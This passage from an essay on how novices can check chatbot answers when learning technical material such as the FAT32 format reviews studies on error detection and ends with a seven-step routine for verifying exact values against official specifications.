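The code made people doubt the incorrect statements, but on average they ended up undecided about them. One participant thought the insights seemed accurate because the facts "mostly matched the code outputs". Sixteen of the 30 people in the code group were beginners at programming or had never done any, and many learners would probably read the code no better than they did.

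The linked steps look far more effective, but the panel also marked each mistake in red, which was possible only because the researchers had planted the mistakes. The experiment shows that people believe a clear, correct warning. It did not test how many errors they would find by following the links themselves, or how often a real system would mark the right ones. It also measured opinions about statements rather than learning.

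### Proposals that still need a test on novices

A teacher can give the chatbot the official specification and instruct it to take every exact value from there, with the section number and the original wording. The chatbot then relies less on recalling rare facts, and the learner can search the document for the quoted words. Results from Jain and colleagues suggest this could work, but their participants were checking general facts rather than learning from technical documents.

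Simple arithmetic is enough to show that GPT-4's attribute byte is false. The six flags in Microsoft's FAT32 specification add up to 0x3F, or 63, so no combination of them can produce 0x4C, or 76. A novice who can read two-digit hexadecimal numbers can work this out without knowing which flags an ordinary file should have.

Some errors would get through. A chatbot can have the right document and still use the wrong values, as in the Munich quartile task. It could also quote the exFAT specification accurately in a lesson on FAT32, or repeat the FAT32 specification's own mistake about tenths of a second. Searching for the quoted words would expose neither error.

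Another proposal is to teach learners the basics before allowing them to use the chatbot. Shoufan and Esmaeil argue that learners can easily check whether a cited reference exists, but need subject knowledge to detect subtler errors, such as flawed reasoning. They cite research in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with only 55% accuracy. This suggests that knowledge matters, but doesn't test whether learners would gain enough of it during a period without the chatbot. The database students in Canada were in the later years of their degree and had answered the question themselves before they consulted the tutor, but its bad advice still lowered their marks on average.

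For a course on disks, the basics could be the few skills needed for checking: reading a byte in hexadecimal, counting to an offset and finding a value in the specification's tables. A teacher could test these skills by asking learners to check ten values, three of them false, against the specification. This takes less time than teaching the whole format, and it would show who is ready to check a chatbot's exact values.

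Learners could also practise on a chatbot designed to make mistakes. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) proposes a programming tutor called AlgoGPT with two modes. In one, the student writes the code and the tutor responds with questions and hints. In the other, the student gives instructions in ordinary language, and the tutor writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to review. As with erroneous worked examples, the student would need to know that the code has flaws, and the tutor would have to reveal any the student missed. This practice might also teach students to look only for the kinds of mistakes the tutor plants.

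### A routine for one lesson

A novice studying alone can combine several of these measures. Nobody has tested the combination, and it protects exact values and code better than it protects explanations.

1. Before opening the chatbot, find the official document for the exact version of the format or tool, and write down a guess at the answer.
2. Ask one narrow question. Request a short reply that lists every exact value separately, with the document's own wording for each.
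3. Search the document for that wording and read the lines around it. If it isn't there, leave the value out of any notes until another source confirms it.
4. Read the explanation once more, looking only for numbers or statements that contradict each other.
5. Try the lesson on two small examples with different known results, using a spare memory stick or a copy. For the attribute byte, an ordinary new file should normally give 0x20, and the same file should give 0x21 after being set to read-only.
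6. If the chatbot disagrees with the document or the experiment, don't ask it to settle the matter. If the document and the experiment disagree with each other, ask a teacher or an experienced user.
7. Close the chatbot and repeat the exercise from memory. Do it again a week later, and check the result against the document.
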